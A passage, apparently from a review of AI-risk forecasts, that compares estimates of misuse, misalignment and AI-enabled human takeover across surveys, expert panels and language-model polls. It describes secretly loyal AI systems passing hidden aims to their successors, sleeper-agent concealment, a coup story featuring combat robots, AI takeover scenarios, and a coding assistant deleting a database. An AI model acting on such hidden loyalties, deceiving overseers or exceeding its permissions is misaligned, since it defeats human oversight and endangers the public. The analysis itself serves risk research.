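| 95% | 1% | 4.75% | 5.75% | 83% |

The bottom row has the same 1% for takeover as Belrose and Pope, though they didn't calculate it this way. Its forecaster assigns most of the risk to misuse but is the least worried of the four overall. All four agree exactly on how often humans would abuse powerful AI, and misuse's share rises from 3% to 83% mainly because misalignment risk falls.

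In this example, raising the chance of successful alignment by 10 points removes 2 points of misalignment risk and adds half a point of misuse risk, so alignment work is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile to someone who thought obedient AI in human hands was more dangerous than misaligned AI. The calculation leaves out the misuse of systems too weak to take over. Including it would raise misuse's share of the risk in every row.

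A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about alignment may need to raise their estimate of misuse risk, depending on the reason for the optimism. They should raise it more if the reason is better methods of making AI follow instructions, and might not need to raise it at all if the reason is robustness or stronger regulation.

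## Seizure of power by people as a separate category, 2025–2026

Dividing AI risk into misuse and misalignment usually puts a terrorist with obedient AI and a president with obedient AI in the same category. But the president, or the head of an AI company, could use it to take lasting power over everyone else, possibly without killing anyone. Earlier estimates counted such a seizure of power as misuse, placed it among "other" risks or left it out.

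80,000 Hours points out in *AI-enabled power grabs* that the course of events after such a takeover might depend on the whims of whoever happened to have dictatorial ambitions. The usual defences against misuse also work less well against such takeovers, because a chief executive can order staff to remove a filter that would stop a terrorist from getting help with a virus.

### How a small group could take over with AI

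In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation, describe how people could seize power using AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

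Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors fear that AI could replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person. They worry most about the armed forces. Militaries will be cautious about weapons that need no soldiers, but competition between states could rush them, and a powerful head of state could push for systems that put his commands above the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, and the new ruler could replace his own supporters.

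The loyalty could also be secret. A company head who had replaced most of his researchers with AI could tell it to build a next generation that secretly served him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the army was using systems with the same hidden aim. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. These experiments show that concealment is possible, but they don't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of retraining and outside testing.

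Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Once AI can improve itself, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its managers could restrict access on security grounds. Davidson and his co-authors imagine one person directing millions of superintelligent systems, which could design weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or hack into robots the army already uses. Controlling a small part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

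Davidson and his co-authors tell a short story set in 2030, in which the US government puts all its advanced AI work under one man, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so on his AI adviser's suggestion he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the head of the project surrounds the White House with combat robots. The story depends on one project being so far ahead that no outsider can find the hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors say the risk of a seizure of power is highest when one project has a large lead or when armies use fully autonomous weapons.

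Davidson and his co-authors say that takeovers by people and takeovers by AI follow similar paths, and that many of the same measures would help against both, such as checking AI systems for hidden aims and protecting them from tampering by insiders. In the online discussion of their report, a commenter asked how to classify a coup whose leader believes he is in charge while the AI systems are using him until they no longer need him. A forecaster who listed human takeover and AI takeover separately would have to decide which category to put that case in.

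### Losing power without a coup

Some researchers expect power to shift without anyone visibly seizing it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI results and now works at Forethought, thinks a small elite could gain extreme power while elections continue, though those elections might no longer matter. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, she doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will still work when officials or companies have vast AI workforces.

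Extreme concentration of power would be a large change from the present. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that definition, a company whose AI did most of the world's work could have extreme power without breaking a law or removing a government.

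Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small, steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no elite seizes power. People influence these partly through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need their work. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve people. Like other slow losses of control, this does not clearly count as either misuse or misalignment.

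### How likely is a human takeover?

When Davidson introduced the coups report, he called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover" and much more neglected. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. He would have said about 2% based on existing political trends alone, without AI. He attributed the difference to fast progress in AI, the lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and a president who was successfully expanding his powers. He also thought there was some risk within five years, but gave no figure.

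Davidson's 10% isn't directly comparable with the estimates of AI takeover, because it is for a coup in one country, which might not last or spread. He and his co-authors think someone who wanted to rule the world might well start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. If, say, a third of such coups led to lasting control of the world, his estimate would imply a risk of about 3% from this route, and other routes would add to it. He also describes a future in which the United States avoids a coup but China's leader uses AI to make his rule permanent.

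Greenblatt's estimates give only an upper limit on the risk of power grabs, which are one part of the 15 percentage points he put on catastrophes other than a misaligned takeover. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave separate forecasts for large economies sliding into authoritarianism, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

### The summit survey of February 2026

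*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees before the event, and these 59 agreed to have their answers shared. Asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

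The question did not mention AI or ask about causes, so the 25% cannot be divided between misuse, misalignment and human takeover. Respondents also disagreed about what the question covered. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future run by AI if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The wording also leaves open whether "human disempowerment" includes a world in which one human rules all the others.

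The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various areas "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

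These scores don't necessarily mean that AI safety leaders now think human takeover is more likely than misaligned takeover, because the value of extra work also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much difference one more person would make. For example, someone might believe that misaligned takeover has a 30% chance of happening and 1,000 people working on it, that human takeover has a 5% chance and 20 people, and that doubling the number of people working on either risk would remove a tenth of it. The first 1,000 extra people on misalignment would then remove 3 percentage points of risk, or 0.003 each, while 20 extra people on human takeover would remove half a point, or 0.025 each. This person would ask for much more work on human takeover while thinking misaligned takeover six times as likely.

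One respondent's ranking had little to do with how probable each risk was. This person thought the community should spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and that authoritarian takeovers were more likely to come from those same agencies. Another respondent said that all the risks deserved far more support and that their own answers mostly reflected how neglected each risk was.

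### Criticism of the survey

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to the summary's claim to represent the leaders of the field. He said the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared a cluster of ideas close to the effective altruism movement, and he guessed that this cluster made up about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Prominent members of the cluster had written memos calling for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put some of these on the reading list before surveying the attendees. He said the result mostly amplified existing voices.

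He also found the low score for misalignment unsurprising. Some respondents probably voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, so more for human takeover meant less for something else. The published averages don't show how many respondents took each approach.

One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected in this way, and that some people had answered after seeing memos and an agenda that stressed human takeover. But he thought the effect was smaller than Kulveit suggested. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers began ranking them by attendees' votes, and those on the risks of obedient AI did well. Many attendees had probably answered before reading much, though he did not have full data. Comparing early answers with late ones would directly test whether the materials influenced them, if the organisers recorded when people replied.

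Another commenter, discussing who was missing, listed five groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The organisers say that people who work on existential risk have probably already decided that it is serious, which would raise the 25% figure. Kulveit's point about the memos casts more doubt on the score for human takeover, because the memos argued for that answer.

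### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover. He gave this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note that he published for feedback a few months before the coups report. Most people who compare the two outcomes assume that rule by a person would be better than rule by a misaligned AI.

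He first argues that the average AI will probably behave better, by human standards, than the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life often does too, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and kind. Like Belrose and Pope, he also thinks developers have much finer control over an AI than society has over a person.

But the average AI won't be the one that takes over. Suppose that ten people's values score between 40 and 60 out of 100, while eight AI systems score 90 and two score 0. The AI systems have the higher average, 72. If only the worst two in each group would seize power, though, the AI rulers score 0 and the human rulers at least 40. Davidson accepts that this is a reason to worry more about AI, because people's values are fairly familiar and an AI's could be almost anything.

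Davidson argues that the push may be weaker than it looks, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control and only partly on what it wants. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI accept control, but developers might still have given it decent values. People willing to take over the world are more likely than others to be narcissists or psychopaths, and some might torture people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson also thinks an AI able to take over would be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a person might make, although a human ruler who took good advice from AI could avoid them too.

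Davidson's strongest doubt about his own case is that developers increasingly train AI on automatically graded tasks, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things of little value to anyone. In the online discussion of Davidson's note, Evan Hubinger agreed with him only if alignment turns out to be easy, and he expected this change in training to make it much harder. Developers have since moved that way, so Hubinger's objection is stronger than it was in January 2025.

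Other commenters argued that an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. A critic replied that no human has ever had unlimited power. Hitler needed his followers, the critic said, but a dictator who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95% of humanity and leave the rest so powerless that the result would be morally close to extinction. One of the original commenters thought the two outcomes were enormously different, since survivors might one day recover their freedom. He also thought that most human desires, including the desire to have everyone cower, require other people. The critic expected AI companions to satisfy such desires just as well.

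How bad a human takeover would be also depends on how many people take part. Davidson told his interviewer that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, because they would bring more moral views, have to compromise, and be less likely to all be psychopaths. He thought that rule by a hundred would still be pretty bad.

### Could a human takeover prevent something worse?

Davidson wrote that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be beneficial because it would end the race between developers that causes much of the danger from misaligned AI. If an AI takeover had a 30% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, a dictator who destroyed only a tenth of that value would cut the expected loss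 from 30% to 10%.

The best reply was that a person who seizes power with AI is most likely living in a world where alignment was going well. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't easily have people watch over it, because most people would oppose the plan. A misaligned AI would probably keep the power. If the chance of an AI takeover in that world was only 5%, the dictator has doubled the expected loss. Another reply was that the prospect of absolute power gives developers a stronger reason to race, which would raise both risks.

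The objection shows how much depends on the relative badness of the two outcomes. Consider a forecaster who gives a 20% chance to AI takeover and a separate 10% chance to human takeover:

| What the split measures | AI takeover | Human takeover | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind of takeover | 20 | 10 | 67 / 33 |
| Value lost, if human takeover is a tenth as bad | 20 | 1 | 95 / 5 |
| Value lost, if human takeover is twice as bad | 20 | 20 | 50 / 50 |
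| Extinction, if it follows a quarter of AI takeovers and 1 in 50 human ones | 5 | 0.2 | 96 / 4 |

Most published splits count events, as in the first row, but the definition of an event can include a value judgement. Under Ord's definition, a dictatorship that destroyed a tenth of humanity's potential would not count, and his share for human takeover would be zero even if he thought such a dictatorship very likely.

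## Expert panels, forecasters and language models on specific causes, 2025–2026

The AI safety leaders who answered the summit survey in February 2026 said which causes deserved more effort, but not how likely each was. A few months earlier, a larger and more varied panel had estimated the probability of each of two dozen AI risks, including weapons, misalignment and the concentration of power.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They included professors, corporate risk managers, government officials and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to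 *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by MIT, one of the two universities behind the study. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

The 24 risks come from a database that merges 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy, human rights or privacy.

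Experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for misalignment and for the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Who directs the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
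| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | People, AI systems or nobody |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | People |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | People, or nobody in particular |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | AI systems |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% | Nobody in particular |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Nobody in particular |

The 17% for misalignment is the sum of its 9% with mitigations and the 8-point drop Saeri and colleagues report. The range for false information follows from their statements that all 24 risks stayed above 5% and that only five, not including false information, stayed above 10%.

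The experts thought catastrophic weapons or cyberattacks slightly more likely than catastrophic misalignment, but the gap is too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment. The two figures also come from different groups of experts, 84 who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and 125 who claimed knowledge of misalignment. Respondents to the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers slightly favoured the risks closest to their own work, and the same tendency could have raised every figure in the table.

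In the one question that the whole panel answered about all 24 risks, members picked up to three that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), and disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Misalignment was not among the top five. Even the most common choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would get if everyone picked three at random.

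In their written comments, the experts disagreed about what misalignment is. Some doubted that AI systems have goals at all. One counted a coding assistant deleting a company's database as misalignment, because the assistant pursues a subtask that conflicts with what its user wants. Another expected many narrow systems with slightly wrong aims to cause a lot of small economic and social harms instead of one disaster. A more worried expert extrapolated from benchmarks that by 2030 AI systems would reliably do software jobs that take a person one or two weeks, and thought that misaligned ones could then attack critical infrastructure.

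Mitigations cut the risk from weapons and the risk from misalignment by a little under half each. The risk from power centralisation fell less, from 18% to 11%. One expert explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which technical measures do little to change. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so experts may have pictured quite different policies.

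### Why nobody can add the 24 figures

The risk categories overlap by design. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Their definition of misalignment mentions AI systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power, so an attempted AI takeover could count under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

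In their comments, experts put the same events in different risk categories. One gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, reasoning that weak regulation leads to racing and unsafe deployment, which lead to dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons. Another counted casualties from AI-assisted drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, although people direct those drones. A third discussed human extinction through loss of control under governance failure, arguing that developers keep the profits of a race while everyone shares the danger.

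The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10% under business as usual, so those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. For example, the first four figures in the table sum to 77.5%, which would be the chance of at least one of those catastrophes if no two ever happened together. The chance would be about 58% if they were independent, and 21.5% if all four were always descriptions of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

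Converting the figures into shares would be no better. Weapons, power centralisation and misalignment would make up about 38%, 32% and 30% of their total, but a single disaster could count toward all three, such as a government losing control of AI weapons it had built to suppress its opponents.

The study's "power centralisation" is also broader than human takeover. It covers any AI-driven concentration of power and wealth that leaves the benefits unfairly distributed, including one in which a few companies become extremely rich without ruling anyone. On the study's scale, an authoritarian takeover is "severe", and only a global collapse of democracy or a permanent authoritarian regime is "catastrophic". Someone who expected an AI-enabled coup in a single country might therefore put no points on catastrophe.

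### A low bar for catastrophe

The panel's probabilities are far higher than those of earlier forecasters, largely because the panel counted much smaller disasters. Participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, depending on the group, but they defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The Delphi study counted disasters that killed at least one million people, and those that killed no one if the losses were large enough.

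The financial threshold may account for much of the difference. The organisers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. They don't seem to have settled whether the losses must come from one event. One expert, rating false information, doubted that any amount of spending could keep the damage below $100 billion over five years. Adding up five years of ordinary fraud and error this way makes a catastrophe very likely, while a forecaster who imagined a single disaster would give a much lower number.

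Saeri and colleagues admit that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million. Revising the scale this way would shift some risks much more than others, probably power centralisation most of all.

The five-level scale may also have shaped the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered. An even spread would put 20% on "catastrophic". If each answer were one-quarter even spread and three-quarters real belief, the even spread would contribute 5 points to every figure. The 21% for weapons would then reflect a belief of about 21.3%, but the 9% for misalignment with mitigations would reflect a belief of only 5.3%. Nobody knows whether one-quarter is the right weight. An effect of that size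 would barely change the highest figures but account for most of the lowest ones, and it might partly explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how many points to assign to catastrophe, and that misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the risks with the most disagreement.

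### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the panel's ninth wave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute used the much higher threshold from its 2022 tournament, asking how likely it was that more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years, first from AI and then from any cause.

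Forecasters answered for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
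| From AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| From any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

Superforecasters were apparently less worried than the experts. Their median, which Liam Robins used in his estimate, was 0.88% by 2050, lower than the experts' figure for slow progress.

The institute also calculated the share of the total that each expert assigned to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the two group medians also gives two-thirds in the rapid scenario.

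By a rough calculation, faster AI progress raised the experts' estimate of AI catastrophe by 8 points and hardly changed their estimate for other causes. In the slow scenario, if the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 points for other causes. The rapid scenario leaves 5 points. If the experts had counted AI-assisted pandemics and wars as ordinary pandemics and wars, the risk from other causes would probably have risen too, unless faster progress also brought better protection against them. These figures are medians from different questions, so the similarity between 4.7 and 5 could be partly luck.

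The written explanations support this reading for some of the panel. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. The first group would presumably attribute most future pandemics and nuclear wars to AI, even if the AI did exactly what its users asked. The 67% is thus AI's share of all catastrophic risk, and it does not show how that share divides between misuse and misalignment.

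The 67% also applies to a future that most of the panel seems to consider unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they did agree, they would do so by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and the rapid scenario requires AI that is also good at physical work by 2030. The experts' overall estimate of AI risk should therefore be closer to the slow figures than to the rapid ones.

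Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller incidents to prompt protective rules first, a hope Patel also expressed in his interview with Greenblatt.

### Smaller disasters and their causes

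The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters have given much lower estimates than experts for extinction, but not for this smaller disaster, so their scepticism seems to be about how far a disaster would spread.

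For this event, the institute summarised the causes that forecasters mentioned in their explanations:

| How often forecasters mentioned it | Cause | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Most often | Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure | Mistakes |
| Most often | Cyberattacks | Mostly misuse |
| Next | Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems | War |
| Less often | Transport accidents | Mistakes |
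| Less often | People deliberately using AI as a weapon | Misuse |

The list has no separate category for misaligned AI, although misalignment could cause some infrastructure failures or cyberattacks. No person ordered the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which came a few weeks after the survey closed. The prominence of infrastructure errors is more surprising, because Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expected severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. The two views are compatible if mistakes cause most disasters that kill 50 people and few that kill a million. However, the list ranks causes by how often they came up, so it gives no probabilities.

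The Delphi panel was probably more pessimistic than the LEAP panel, even allowing for differences between their questions. Both LEAP groups gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031. If that forecast assumed, like the institute's 50% for 2035, that the event happens by 2050, the overall chance is about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters; otherwise it is 25%. The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, by an earlier date, with the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times as high. However, they could also count damage to democracy and privacy, which the LEAP event did not include, and some of them apparently added up years of losses.

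Among misuses of AI, the institute has the firmest baseline figures for cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The $24 billion difference is roughly what the experts attribute to faster AI. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised deception to drive the increase. Misuse could cause losses on this scale without approaching a catastrophe in which a large part of humanity dies.

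### Democracies that become authoritarian

The LEAP panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian, which bears on the risk of human takeover. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' political systems, currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

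Experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast is hard to compare with Davidson's 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, because it covers any slide into authoritarianism, including one in which an elected government gradually weakens the courts and the press, and AI might not be the main cause. The panel seems at least as worried about political decline as Davidson is about coups, but the forecast includes countries that might return to democracy by 2045, whereas Davidson is most concerned about a ruler whom nobody can remove.

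### AI and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied biological misuse in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which it called the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then to estimate it again assuming that language models had reached certain abilities.

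*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if the models had reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. If the yearly risk stayed constant, these rates would add up to about 3% and 14% over ten years.

The fivefold increase suggests that four-fifths of the epidemic risk in that future would come from AI. This is the clearest estimate by any of these panels of what AI adds to a specific danger, but it could be too high as an estimate of misuse for two reasons. "Human-caused" could include accidental releases as well as attacks. Anyone told that language models had matched the virologists would also learn that AI was advancing quickly, and might raise their estimate for reasons unrelated to the models' help.

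The Forecasting Research Institute later tested how well some of these forecasters could predict the results of a randomised trial. The trial, run by the research group Active Site, measured whether access to mid-2025 language models improved people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028.

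Forecasters also estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found that a language model improved performance fivefold. This suggests they see skill as a major obstacle but not the only one, as one would expect if few people want to cause an epidemic. Amodei's argument for worrying about misuse depends on how many such people there are, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

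Sharing the trial's results and one another's forecasts brought the estimates much closer together, whereas months of debate in the 2022 tournament had changed few minds about AI extinction. This may be because a trial gives everyone the same new fact about a question fairly close to the one they are forecasting, and no comparable trial exists for an AI takeover.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from killing a tenth of humanity, which would take about 8,000 times as many deaths. How much of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from epidemics therefore depends on how often a large one would grow that much. AI adds 1.2 points to the yearly risk in the experts' median forecast, or about 0.29 expected epidemics over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050. The LEAP panel's median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress. Combining the two gives:

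| Epidemics that go on to kill a tenth of humanity | Catastrophe risk added by 2050 | As a share of the LEAP panel's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 points | under 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 points | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.9 points | 58% |

The table holds the yearly risk constant for 25 years and combines forecasts from people who were imagining different levels of AI progress. Even so, the most important number is the one in the left-hand column, for which history provides hardly any evidence because nobody has ever caused an epidemic on anything like that scale. Two people could agree on every forecast in the epidemic study and still disagree about whether misuse is a minor part of the risk of mass death from AI or most of it.

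### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broad question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about human extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. He reports their answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and chose the most likely primary cause from four options. Kauk repeated the question five times at every reasoning level each model offered.

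The models' median answer was 10% and their mean was 10.2%. Their answers varied far less than those of the AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers.

Their answers on the cause were even more uniform:

| Primary cause | Share of answers | What the option covered |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ("rogue AI") | 88% | AI systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive people |
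| Competitive pressures ("AI race") | 10% | Companies or armed forces that deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it |
| Organisational failures | 1% | Accidents, leaks and suppressed safety concerns |
| Malicious use | about 0% | People who deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm |

Kauk randomised the order of the options so that none gained from being listed first. Of the 241 models, 221 chose loss of control in most of their runs, and the pattern hardly differed between models from American and Chinese developers.

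### Why 88% is not a share of the risk

The 88% is the percentage of answers that put loss of control first. A model had to name exactly one cause, however close the others came. These three invented sets of beliefs would all produce the same answer:

| | Belief A | Belief B | Belief C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 94% | 51% | 28% |
| Competitive pressures | 3% | 0% | 24% |
| Organisational failures | 2% | 0% | 24% |
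| Malicious use | 1% | 49% | 24% |

In a survey of a thousand models with belief B, loss of control would get 100% and malicious use 0%, although each model thought the two almost equally likely. With four options, a model's first choice needs a probability of only a little more than 25%. If the models chose consistently, the average probability behind Kauk's figures could therefore be as low as 22% for loss of control and as high as almost 50% for malicious use. The true numbers, if a language model has any, could lie anywhere in between. Asking each model to divide 100 points among the causes would have given a result much closer to a conditional share.

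The options also favoured loss of control for this event. The examples of malicious use included propaganda, censorship and surveillance, which are unlikely to end humanity by themselves. Human takeover was not an option, so a scenario in which a dictator used AI would have had to go under malicious use or another option. A catastrophe in which someone deliberately released an uncontrollable AI system counted as malicious use, even though the harm would come from loss of control. The prompt included a note that the causes can interact.

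The event in the question affects the answers as much as the options do. If Kauk had asked about the LEAP panel's smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage), the models might well have chosen malicious use far more often.

### An echo of published estimates?

Kauk does not treat the answers as 241 independent judgements. Developers train models on much of the same text, which includes expert surveys and probably this question. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, polls, researchers, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Several well-known estimates are also 10%, including Ord's figure for unaligned AI and the median in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers. A model that had learned these estimates would give about 10% without weighing any evidence.

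Much of the writing about human extinction from AI concerns systems that escape human control, as Ord's and Carlsmith's arguments do, so a model trained on it will tend to name that danger as the cause. Developers then shape the model's behaviour, which could also make answers more alike. Kauk warns that AI systems may in this way give people a false impression of consensus about AI risk.

Two results do not look like simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. Kauk's statistical model puts a typical answer at 7.0% for a language model that costs 3 cents per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and at 13.2% for one that costs $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best estimate, but it raised the upper end of the range by up to 2.7 points. One might expect this pattern if capable models understood something about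 their own abilities. But price is a rough proxy for capability, and a larger model may simply remember more of the literature on AI risk.

Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with one another more closely. The standard deviation of the answers was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released since. Kauk notes that the closer agreement could come from better-grounded answers or just from more shared training data. He proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training and asking the question again. If the new answers varied widely, or if malicious use began to appear among the causes, that would be strong evidence that today's models are repeating what people have written.

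## The estimates compared by community

People who have published estimates of AI risk were rarely answering the same question. Only six sources have figures both for AI systems acting against people's wishes and for people directing AI to do harm, and several of those figures are upper limits.

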